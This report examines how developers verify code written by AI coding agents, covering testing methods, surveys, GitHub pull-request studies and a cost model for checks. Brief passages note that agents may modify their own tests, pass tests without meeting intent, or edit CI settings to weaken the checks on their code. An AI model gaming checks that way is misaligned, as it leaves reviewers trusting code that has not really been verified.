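# What Drives Developers to Verify AI-Generated Code

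## What it means to verify code, and what changes when an agent writes it

Verifying code means finding out whether it does what it should. Programmers do this by reading the code, running it on examples, trying to break it, or proving mathematical statements about it. A verification practice is a way of checking code that a team uses habitually. Teams have always differed in how much they verify. These differences matter more now that many developers work with coding agents, which are AI systems such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot that write code, run commands, edit files and test their own work.

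Developers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project's main code, and someone normally checks it then. On GitHub, the main site where developers host code, agents drafted 17% of new pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when the count reached 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

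Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define verification in this setting as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's output is correct, including whether it meets constraints the user never stated. These constraints cause much of the trouble, and can do so even in a very small change.

### One small change, six ways to check it

An online shop wants to accept discount codes. The code SAVE10 should take 10 percent off an order, and the shop keeps its totals in whole cents. A developer, or an agent, writes this in the language Python:

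```python
def apply_discount(total, code):
    percent = int(code.removeprefix("SAVE"))
    return total - total * percent // 100
```

The function strips the word SAVE from the discount code, turns the rest into a number and subtracts that percentage, rounding the discount down to a whole cent. It works for every code the shop intends to use, but it has at least two faults.

The oldest check is human review. At Google, another engineer confirms that a change is appropriate and does what its author claims. A good reviewer of the discount function might ask whether the discount should cover shipping, whether a customer may combine two codes, and who keeps the leftover fraction of a cent. No tool would raise these questions unprompted, because the answers depend on what the shop intends and aren't in the code. Review requires a second person's time, attention and knowledge of the business,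 and reviewers lose focus on long changes. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team.

Static analysis means examining source code for defects without running it. The usual tool is a linter, which scans code for suspicious patterns and poor style. A type checker is similar but looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a number belongs. Suppose the first draft misspelled `percent` in its last line. Python would not raise an error until a customer used a discount code, but a linter would report the unknown name within seconds. Google's list of typical catches also includes tests that never run and badly formed logging statements that would crash the program. The developer only has to turn the tool on and deal with its warnings. But a linter would miss a mistake in the arithmetic, because nothing in the source shows that SAVE10 means a percentage.

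A unit test runs a small piece of code, such as a single function, and compares the result with an answer that somebody worked out beforehand:

```python
def test_ten_percent():
    assert apply_discount(2000, "SAVE10") == 1800
```

This test would fail if the function added the discount instead of subtracting it. The developer has to think of the example and know its answer. After that, the test takes almost no effort, and most of its value comes from running it again whenever anyone changes the code. In test-driven development (TDD), the developer first writes a failing test of this kind, then writes the code that makes it pass, and then tidies the code.

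Both faults in the function survive the unit test, because nobody thought of the cases that expose them. Property-based testing attacks this weakness. The developer states a rule that every output must obey, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. With Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, the rule might be that a discounted price never falls below zero and never exceeds the original total:

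```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0), st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_price_in_range(total, percent):
    price = apply_discount(total, f"SAVE{percent}")
    assert 0 <= price <= total
```

The search would find a discount above 100 percent. Hypothesis reports the simplest failing case it can find, something like a one-cent order with the code SAVE200, which the function prices at minus one cent.

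Finding the right rule is harder than it looks. An example in the Hypothesis documentation tests a sorting function by checking that the output is in order and has the same set of values as the input. A sort that dropped duplicates would pass both checks. Another example from the same project compares the output with that of Python's built-in sort, which catches this error but requires a trusted second implementation.

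Fuzzing requires less of the developer. A fuzzer runs a program on masses of generated inputs to make it crash or misbehave. Google's *What can Atheris do?* (2020) introduced a fuzzer for Python that watches how the program executes on each input and uses this to look for interesting paths through the code. The developer writes a short function that passes the generated data to the code under test. For the shop, the fuzzer would soon try the word SAVE with no number after it. This would expose the second fault: Python cannot turn an empty piece of text into a number, so the function would stop with an error, and a customer who mistyped a code might see a broken checkout page. The fuzzer would not report SAVE200, because a negative price does not crash the program.

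The two results differ because of the oracle, which is whatever a tool uses to determine whether an output is right or wrong. The unit test uses the worked answer of 1800, the property-based test uses a rule, and the simplest fuzzer uses a crash. A crash is a crude but useful oracle. Google's fuzzer ran a library for reading the YAML file format that, according to its documentation, should raise only one kind of error. The fuzzer found many others, which pointed to flaws in the library. A second implementation can also serve as an oracle. Google fed the same internet addresses to two libraries that should decode them identically, and one unusual address led to two completely different websites. A shop that replaced an old discount function with a new one could compare the two in the same way.

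Formal verification goes furthest. It proves by machine-checked mathematics that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, the specification sits at the top of the function:

```
method ApplyDiscount(total: int, percent: int) returns (price: int)
  requires 0 <= total && 0 <= percent <= 100
  ensures 0 <= price <= total
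```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which every caller must meet, and Dafny checks that each one does. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the function returns. If the developer left out the limit of 100, the proof would fail, exposing the SAVE200 fault. With the limit in place, a finished proof covers every permitted total and percentage, including those no test tried. When a proof fails, the developer has to work out whether the code is wrong or the prover needs help proving a true statement, which can be difficult, according to Dafny's guide.

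This specification is also too weak, because a function that always returned a price of zero would satisfy it. The guide shows the same problem with a function for absolute values. If the only condition is that the result must not be negative, a function that always returns 0 meets it. A stronger postcondition, `price == total - total * percent / 100`, would fix the discount specification, but it nearly repeats the code. A specification for sorting is much simpler than the program, but one for a discount is about as long, and a developer who misunderstood the shop's offer would probably make the same mistake in both the specification and the code.

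Engineers keep the other checks even where proof works well. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a method for building security software with agents. The method has four automatic checks and ranks machine-checked proof as the strongest, because a proof holds for all inputs and a test only for the inputs it tries. It still includes tests against independent implementations, since these can reveal faults the proof doesn't cover.

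Linters, type checkers and existing test suites are routine checks, which run unattended and need little thought from the developer. Property-based testing, fuzzing and formal verification are rigorous checks, which explore many cases or prove a property. Human review belongs to neither group. The two groups differ as much in the human effort they need as in their strength. A fuzzer also runs unattended, but only after someone has decided what inputs to give it and what counts as a failure.

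### Available, run, acted on

"Adopting" a check can mean that the tool is available to the team, that the team runs it, or that developers act on what it finds. Bugs get fixed only in the third case. The shop could install Hypothesis, run the price test every night, and receive a report about SAVE200 every morning, but it would keep selling at negative prices if nobody fixed the bug.

Google measures its own tools at the third level. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct and they did not understand it. This category is broader than false alarms, which are warnings that the developer has no good reason to act on. A tool's fix rate is the share of its warnings that developers act on.

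Standard practice is a higher bar. A check meets it when most professional teams run it by default on most production changes, and when a failure stops the change. This excludes methods widely used only at a handful of large companies, tools that enthusiasts start by hand or that teams use only before an annual audit, and advice that developers can ignore. At Google, for example, developers can ignore the warnings that appear during code review, but not the "presubmit" checks, which block a change from entering the shared code. Such a rule is called a merge gate. It still counts if a team lead can override it, as long as the change stays out when nobody intervenes.

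A check that misses this bar can still be well established in a niche. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which requires more verification, and greater independence from the people who do it, when the software is more critical. Few web development shops work under a similar standard.

### What a coding agent changes

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that agents' pull requests on GitHub merge several times faster than those of human authors. They also note that published studies contradict each other on whether agents' changes are larger than human ones. Wang and colleagues report that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report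 2025* reports that the size of pull requests grew by 51.3% in the company's own data on 22,000 developers, but Faros AI is a vendor in this market.

The total amount of code matters more to a reviewer than the size of any single change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Fast change also makes automatic checks more valuable. Google's *Testing Overview* says of software in general that the faster a team wants to change its systems, the more it needs a fast way to test them.

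The second change is that the person who answers for a function may never have read it, whereas a programmer who writes one by hand more or less understands it by the time it is finished. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Addy Osmani's essay on code review quotes the developer Peter Steinberger as saying, "I don't read much code anymore." When a machine writes the code, people have to rebuild during review the understanding they used to get from writing it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, calls this "verification debt", according to the trade publication LeadDev.

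Developers have more reason to read an agent's code than a compiler's machine code, which programmers stopped reading decades ago. A compiler translates a precise text by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess at whatever the request left open. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* adds that agents may modify their own tests. Skipping the reading is still tempting because it usually has no bad consequences. If 95 of an agent's 100 changes are correct, a developer who approves everything unread is right 95 times.

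The third change, which favors checking, is that an agent can run the checks itself. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) draws on the published accounts of well-known developers, among them Simon Willison, who lets an agent run the relevant few of a project's 1,500 tests while it works and the whole suite at the end. Willison also finds that agents use linters and type checkers when they have them. Checks that a tired developer would skip now take some computing time but no willpower.

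When an agent writes both the code and the tests, however, passing tests are weaker evidence that the code is correct. Suppose the shop's instruction had read "SAVE10 takes 10 off", meaning ten percent, and the agent took it to mean ten dollars. It would write code that reduces a $50 order to $40 and a test that expects $40, and the test would pass. A quick trial by hand might miss the mistake too, because both readings give the same price on a $100 order. Sion and April describe this as code and tests that share one misreading of the specification, and they identify two further problems. If the task ends when the tests pass, the agent can satisfy the tests without satisfying the intent behind them. Even an agent that has understood everything correctly tests only the cases it thought of, so a later change can break the others unnoticed. The developer then has to check whether the tests capture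 what the shop wanted, and Wang and colleagues argue that this moves the effort of verification without reducing it.

### What decides whether a check spreads

The six checks on the discount function differ in what they find, but their usefulness alone does not explain which of them developers keep up. Seven drivers bear on that:

- Every check costs time or money, and the person who pays for it is often not the one who bears the loss when somebody skips it.
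- Friction and false alarms wear down a developer's willingness to look at a tool's reports, including the correct ones.
- Some checks demand skill and steady discipline, which are hardest to keep up close to a deadline.
- Setup effort falls due before the first bug turns up, as with the function that connects a fuzzer to the code.
- Rigorous checks need a specification, or at least a rule, and somebody has to know what the software should do precisely enough to write it down.
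- Company rules can take the decision away from the individual developer, most directly through a merge gate.
- Laws, industry standards and customers can impose requirements from outside, whatever the company itself would have chosen.

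## How much AI-generated code is checked today

Most developers who use coding agents look over the code in some way before merging it. About half say they carefully review most or all of it, and only a minority rely on automated tests or a second person. Public GitHub data is harder to interpret because agents' changes get either far less human attention than human changes or about the same, depending on what researchers count as a review.

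### What developers report

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey that university researchers ran in August and September 2026, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. The researchers recruited users of coding agents mainly through LinkedIn and referrals, and partly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They offered US$6 for a valid response and received 583 submissions, many of them careless or fake. They removed duplicates, failed attention checks, five submissions in which the respondent claimed to be a bot or language model, and 251 that took less than 13 minutes, which left 203. This screening makes the remaining answers more believable, but it may also have removed real developers who answered quickly, and they may be the ones who rush their code reviews.

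Developers usually check an agent's code by reading it themselves, without a second reviewer. Of those surveyed, 63% said they compare the code with the requirements, 56% that they inspect the diff (the list of lines added and removed), and 53% that they try to understand the approach. Only 38% rely on automated tests or on continuous integration, a service that builds and tests each proposed change. Another developer reviews the code for 21%, and 12% use another AI tool to review it.

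Developers often don't read AI-generated code completely. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Fifty-five percent found large changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

Agents also take actions that don't appear in the code, such as running commands, reading files and connecting to outside services, and they may ask the developer for permission first. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

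The 61% is easy to overinterpret because it includes anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without much scrutiny, which can be sensible when a command is familiar and harmless. The share of all respondents who often did this for any single type ranged from 21% (reading secrets and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools).

Surprisingly, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved without looking, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and get used to approving. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved more readily than others for six of the seven types.

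Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found more careful habits in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a developer trusts the AI instead of reading what it wrote. They recruited 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience, nearly all through their own contacts, and watched each work with an agent for 45 minutes. The nine who were working within their own expertise reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

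The same researchers also emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, received 249 replies and analyzed 99. These developers reported changing the agent's code about half the time. Huang and colleagues say they deliberately sought people who were positive about AI. Developers in the 13 sessions were probably more careful than usual because they were explaining their work aloud to a researcher. The study is good evidence of how experienced developers check code when they make the effort, but weaker evidence of how often they do so.

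Scientists who write code check it differently from other developers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 written accounts, each describing one recent task done with an AI tool. The study recruited respondents through mailing lists and online communities for scientific programming in July and August 2025, and most worked at American universities. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

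Part of this pattern comes from how O'Brien and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer clearly meant a test suite, and they did not count people who mentioned only looking at a plot as having run the code. The reported share who ran the code is therefore too low, and the sorting may have missed a few real test suites. The gap is still too large for the sorting alone to explain.

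Running code once is a weak check. In the shop example, running it with SAVE10 would show the right price but would not reveal that SAVE200 gives a negative one. The check is even weaker in science, where programmers often do not know what the right answer should look like. Respondents' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the methods they used, but it rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

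### Two surveys with a commercial interest

Sonar sells SonarQube, a static analysis tool. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), the company's main findings are that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct and that only 48% always check it before committing it, which means saving it to the project's history. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people online in October 2025, nearly all of them in software engineering, and all had used AI at work in the past year. Some came from its own user forum, whose members the company thanked in Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*

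Sonar asked developers to rate the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" on a five-point scale. Of the respondents, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. In its headline, Sonar counted only those who completely agreed as always checking. Including those who somewhat agreed would raise the share to 75%. A developer who skips the check on a spelling fix might answer "somewhat agree" and be counted among those who do not always check.

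The 96% figure has the same weakness. It covers everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that AI code is functionally correct, and few engineers would probably say the same of a colleague's code. The figures are also repeated without their qualifiers. ITPro, a technology news site, wrote that "fewer than half say they review it before committing", leaving out the word "always".

Sonar uses these numbers to promote its own product, SonarQube. The web page for its *Developer Survey report* recommends SonarQube under the heading "The solution: Automated verification." The company also reports that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code, but firms that buy such a tool may already have been more careful. Only a quarter of the respondents used agents regularly, so the survey mostly describes developers working with chatbots and code suggestions.

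LeadDev's survey a year later had a similar sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe who took part, 325 finished. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results for the news site VentureBeat but doesn't describe how LeadDev found the respondents. In the survey, 82% said developers at their organizations still read most or all of the AI's code themselves before merging it. But 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do without following all its details, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

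LeadDev's 82% and Sonar's 48% are compatible. LeadDev's respondents described their organizations and could answer "most", while Sonar's described themselves and had to agree to "always". Managers may also overestimate how much their teams review.

A sponsor can shape a survey without falsifying answers, by influencing which questions are asked and which results are emphasized. Sonar gains if readers conclude that developers aren't checking. CodeRabbit gains if they conclude that humans cannot keep up, and LeadDev's report highlights the 45% who named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that nobody can read all the code line by line, "so people skim". He may well be right. The finding that 58% understand the intent but not the details fits the university survey, where half sometimes approved code they did not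 fully understand. Vendor figures deserve more trust when independent researchers find much the same thing, as they did here.

### What the pull requests show

Pull requests record some of what developers did, and tests are the easiest part to count. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Test code changed in 60.1% of the pull requests with traces of an agent and in 59.4% of the rest.

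The near-tie is misleading, because projects differ both in how much they use agents and in how much they test. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size within the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for those involving an agent. In a project where half of the human pull requests change tests, that would mean about 62% of those involving agents do. Agents' pull requests more often added tests and less often modified or deleted existing ones. Changing an existing test is less self-contained than adding one, because it requires knowing what the old test was for.

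The share is lower in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed Java or Python code, most of them in Python. Of these, 49.6% also changed tests. According to Milanese and colleagues, who summarize the work, the agents' tests increased coverage, the share of new lines that tests run, in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Existing tests already ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, so a Python developer who relies on them leaves most of the new code untested.

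Agents' pull requests do not seem more likely to be merged when they include tests. In the Java and Python sample, projects merged 62% of the pull requests with tests and 77% of those without. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found largely similar merge rates for both. It also found that pull requests with tests tend to be larger and take longer, which may explain the gap in the Java and Python sample.

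Human review is harder to count. Three groups measured it in public GitHub projects: Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*; Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*; and Agarwal and colleagues. Their results depend heavily on how they define review.

| Study | Pull requests | What the researchers counted | With an agent | Human |
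|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Merged; a person submitted them | No feedback from anyone but the submitter and bots | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, in projects with both kinds | No human took a visible part in the review | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | No human review | about 12% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | From about May 2025 on | Only the submitting developer examined the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |

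Estimates of the share of human-written code that gets no human review range from 14% to 69%. Reviewing habits are unlikely to differ that much between broadly similar sets of projects, so some of the range probably comes from how review is measured. Duma and colleagues, for example, count a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not distinguish silent approval from no review. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

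Agarwal and colleagues found a clearer trend over time in the full histories of 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests. Skipped reviews were concentrated in a minority of projects, and the typical project's rate was close to zero throughout. Projects that skipped review did so far more often for changes to tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), which suggests that developers focused their reviews on changes that looked risky.

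Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents' code. Both trends can hold if reviewers look at more changes but spend less time on each.

Projects did merge some risky changes without outside review. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied pull requests from June and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. When an agent had changed both the program and the systems that test and deploy it, projects merged between 43.1% and 56.2% of the pull requests without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. An agent that can edit the continuous integration settings can weaken the tests its own code has to pass, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed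 merging was most common during this period, so the figures may have improved since.

When reviewers engage with AI-generated code, they seem to work harder on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

### Why stated and observed checking differ

A developer can read every line of an agent's change, run the tests, fix mistakes and merge the result, and GitHub may show no review. This probably explains much of the gap between the surveys and the pull requests. The best evidence is that, in the data of Gao and colleagues, only 83 of 4,751 merged pull requests from bot accounts (1.7%) got no human response, compared with 79% of those that a person submitted after working with an agent. Somebody else has to check a bot's work in public, but a person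 who submits a change may have already checked it on their own computer, or may not have checked it at all.

Visible human review varies by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible exchange of feedback and no reviewer corrections in 79.1% of 364 merged pull requests inspected by hand. Among these, people visibly took part in 29 of the 49 pull requests from GitHub Copilot but only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. One explanation, from *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), is that projects accept an agent's fixes like a maintainer's own work when the person running the agent can also merge them, as with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. One project merged a code deletion submitted under a human's name, while the same deletion stalled under a bot's.

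Maintainers also merged their own work without approval before agents came along. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* covers, 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved were merged anyway, 88% of them by their author. Maintainers who silently merge an agent's code may therefore be applying an old habit to code they did not write.

Self-reports probably overstate checking. People misremember how often they do routine things, and few like to admit that they approve code unread, even in an anonymous survey. The two kinds of evidence also cover different people. The pull requests come from public projects, many run by volunteers, while about half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* worked on proprietary or confidential code, where company rules on review may be stricter or just different.

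The evidence suggests that the person who asked an agent for a change usually looks at it in some way, and that a second person does so less often. The largest unknown is how closely the first person looks.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies compares what developers say about checking with what the same developers do. A recorded approval does not show how long the reviewer spent on the change or whether they would have noticed a fault. A pull request does not show which tests, linters and type checkers the agent ran while it worked, although these are the checks that agents make easiest. The repository studies do not cover private company code, and none of these studies connects the amount of checking to the defects that reach users.

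Even less is known about rigorous checks. Researchers have counted test files, comments, approvals and merge times, but not how often teams run a fuzzer, a property-based test or a proof on an agent's code, so nobody knows whether the share is one percent or five.

The reasons behind developers' choices are also largely unstudied. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to study them. The researchers collected 163 survey responses from software professionals in Finland between December 2025 and February 2026, and they plan to interview 20 to 50 people. In some interviews, they will discuss one practice at a time, such as refusing to let an AI review AI-generated code, and keep asking why it matters until the person names a goal or value, such as professional integrity.

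## What a check costs, and who gains from it

Whether a team runs a check depends on how its cost and benefit look to the person who decides, who may be a developer, a team lead or a head of engineering. For that person, checking a change to the code pays when

```
s × p × d × L  >  S/n + r + a × h
```

The left side is the loss the decider can expect to avoid on one change, and the right side is the cost of checking that change.

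- `p` is the chance that the change contains a defect.
- `d` is the chance that this check catches the defect when no other check would.
- `L` is the loss if the defect reaches users.
- `s` is the share of that loss that the decider bears.
- `S` is the cost of setting up the check, and `n` is the number of changes it will cover.
- `r` is the cost of running the check on one change.
- `a` is the average number of false alarms per change, and `h` is the cost of handling one.

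`d` is easy to overestimate. A linter that spots a misspelled name saves nothing if a unit test would have failed on the same line, and Google has found that other checks catch many defects first.

*A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) presents a more detailed model of the same kind. It also starts from a fixed setup cost and a running cost, but adds the cost of fixing each defect that a check finds. Since somebody has to fix the defect either way, `L` should include only the extra loss from finding it late. In the model, the chance of finding a defect also depends on how long the check runs. This matters for fuzzing, where a longer run costs more and usually finds more.

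Few developers do this calculation, and few could, because they don't know `p` or `L` for their own code. The inequality still helps in working out what would change their decision.

### An invented example

Suppose 2% of a company's changes contain a defect, each defect that ships costs $5,000, and a new check would catch 30% of the defects that everything else misses. The check would save 0.02 × 0.30 × $5,000, or $30 a change.

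The check costs $20,000 to set up, which comes to $2 a change over 10,000 changes. Each run costs $0.50. The check raises a false alarm on every second change, and a developer spends $10 worth of time on each false alarm, which adds $5 a change. The total is $7.50 a change, and the company as a whole gets back $4 for every $1 it spends.

The team that decides whether to check may bear only 20% of the loss, while other departments and customers bear the rest. In that case, a check saves the team $6 a change but costs it $7.50, so the team skips it. The team would break even if it bore 25% of the loss.

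If coding agents triple the number of changes and also handle the false alarms at $0.50 each, the cost falls to about $1.42 a change and the same team adopts the check. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Cost per change | Before agents | Three times the changes | Cheaper alarms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | $2.00 | $0.67 | $2.00 | $0.67 |
| Running | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
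| False alarms | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | $7.50 | $6.17 | $2.75 | $1.42 |
| The team gains $6.00, so it | skips | skips | adopts | adopts |

In this example, the extra volume alone would not persuade the team, because false alarms made up two-thirds of the original cost and increase with the number of changes. Volume would matter more for a check that is expensive to set up but rarely raises a false alarm.

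Agents could also raise some costs. If an agent ran the check ten times per change, the running cost would rise to $5 and the total to $5.92, which would eliminate nearly all of the team's gain. An agent might also dismiss real warnings along with the false ones, which would lower `d`. At a cost of $1.42, `d` could fall from 30% to about 7% before the team lost money.

### Why human review gets harder to afford

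Human review takes almost no setup. Nearly all of the time goes into reviewing individual changes, so the total grows with the number of changes. If a review takes 30 minutes, a team that makes 50 changes a week spends 25 hours reviewing. At 150 changes a week, it spends 75 hours, almost two full-time jobs. To review all 150 in 25 hours, reviewers would have to spend only ten minutes on each.

If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100, the half-hour review costs $50, more than the $30 the company saves with the check in the example. This comparison understates the value of review, because a reviewer can notice that the code does the wrong thing altogether and learns how the code works. But a team lead looking at the weekly hours will still be tempted to cut them.

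Studies of real projects mostly measure comments, rounds of review and waiting time, which only roughly indicate how long reviewers spend. These measures suggest that agents' pull requests take more work to review than human ones, even though they merge faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than human ones, which is consistent with the extra review rounds that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites.

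Review effort differs a lot between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that those from GitHub Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average. Those from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Claude Code's pull requests also had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with fewer than 100 for every other agent. Reviewers may put off a big change until the next morning, so the wait doesn't show how long the review took.

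Some teams leave code review to AI agents. Duma and colleagues looked at agents' pull requests in popular projects and found that, of those with any recorded review, 59% had been reviewed only by other agents. Other teams have started reviewing code where they previously did not. Agarwal and colleagues found a fall in unreviewed merges, which has probably added to human reviewers' workload.

Reviewing some pull requests more closely than others takes less effort than reviewing them all closely. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests merged instantly, while others led to long exchanges that the agent often abandoned. A model trained for the study used simple signals, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review. A team that looked only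 at the 20% the model ranked highest would find 69% of the demanding ones. That would help a team plan its time, but a change that takes a lot of effort to review doesn't necessarily contain a defect.

### How often AI-written code goes wrong

The best evidence on `p` comes from studies that follow code after it has been merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for merged pull requests that a later one repaired within 30 days. In popular GitHub projects in the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, although the margin of error runs from 1.10 to 2.39.

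This study's strength is its strict definition of a repair. In its larger sample of agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a bug fix that touched one of the same files, but many of those fixes had nothing to do with the agent's change. The researchers therefore had a language model judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. When the model decided that one did, a human checker agreed 90% of the time. Under this definition, only 4.5% of the agent pull requests counted as repaired.

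Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached a similar result with a different method and newer data. They tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines that agents wrote and 2.7% of the lines that people wrote. After adjusting for the project and the type of file, the rate of bug fixes was 49% higher for agents' lines, again with a wide margin of error (5% to 112%). Agents' lines were no more likely than human ones to be changed or deleted overall, so the difference was in bug fixes. Some of the "human" lines probably came from AI suggestions that left no trace, which would make the true gap larger.

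Other studies found the opposite for some agents. Kraishan found that within 90 days, projects reverted, or undid, 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11.5% of human ones. The rate for Devin, another coding agent, was 14.5%, and the rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often.

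Revert rates are a weaker guide to defects than repairs are. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit to its most-changed file had a message that sounded like a revert. That commit could have been undoing something else, especially in a file that changes often. This may be why Kraishan's revert rate for Claude Code is 10.5%, while *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* puts it at 1.1%. When something breaks, developers may also prefer to ask the agent for a fix rather than revert the change. Kraishan also points out that people may give agents small, well-defined tasks that seldom need undoing.

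The evidence on security conflicts too. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit and found that agents introduced serious warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line. Kraishan searched the added lines for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Neither method confirms that an attacker could exploit the code. The mix of programming languages may also matter, since *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that security differences between likely AI-written code and matched human code depend on the language.

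A rise in bug fixing after a project adopts an agent is also hard to interpret. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the share of commits that fix bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The agent may have created more bugs, or developers may have used it to clear a backlog of old ones. The second explanation has some support, because when a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to that file came from an agent less often than chance would predict.

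Vendors report much larger effects. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) summarizes data from Faros AI. As teams used more AI, bugs per developer rose by 54% and completed tasks per developer by 33.7%, which works out to roughly 15% more bugs per task. Incidents in live systems per merged pull request rose by 242.7%, but Faros did not trace them to particular changes. Ardan Labs, a training and consulting firm, cautions that companies that adopt AI aggressively may differ from others in workload and deadlines.

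The two studies of repairs are the most convincing, because they compare code within the same projects and agree despite using different methods. They suggest that agents' code needs fixing about one and a half times as often as human code. In the invented example, multiplying `p` by 1.6 would raise the team's gain from $6 to $9.60 a change, so the team would adopt the check even at the old cost of $7.50. If the number of changes also tripled, the company would have 960 defects instead of 200.

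Reviewers can't easily tell which changes will need fixing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent pull requests that later needed a repair with those that did not, and the two groups looked almost identical at the time of merging, except in their number of commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair.

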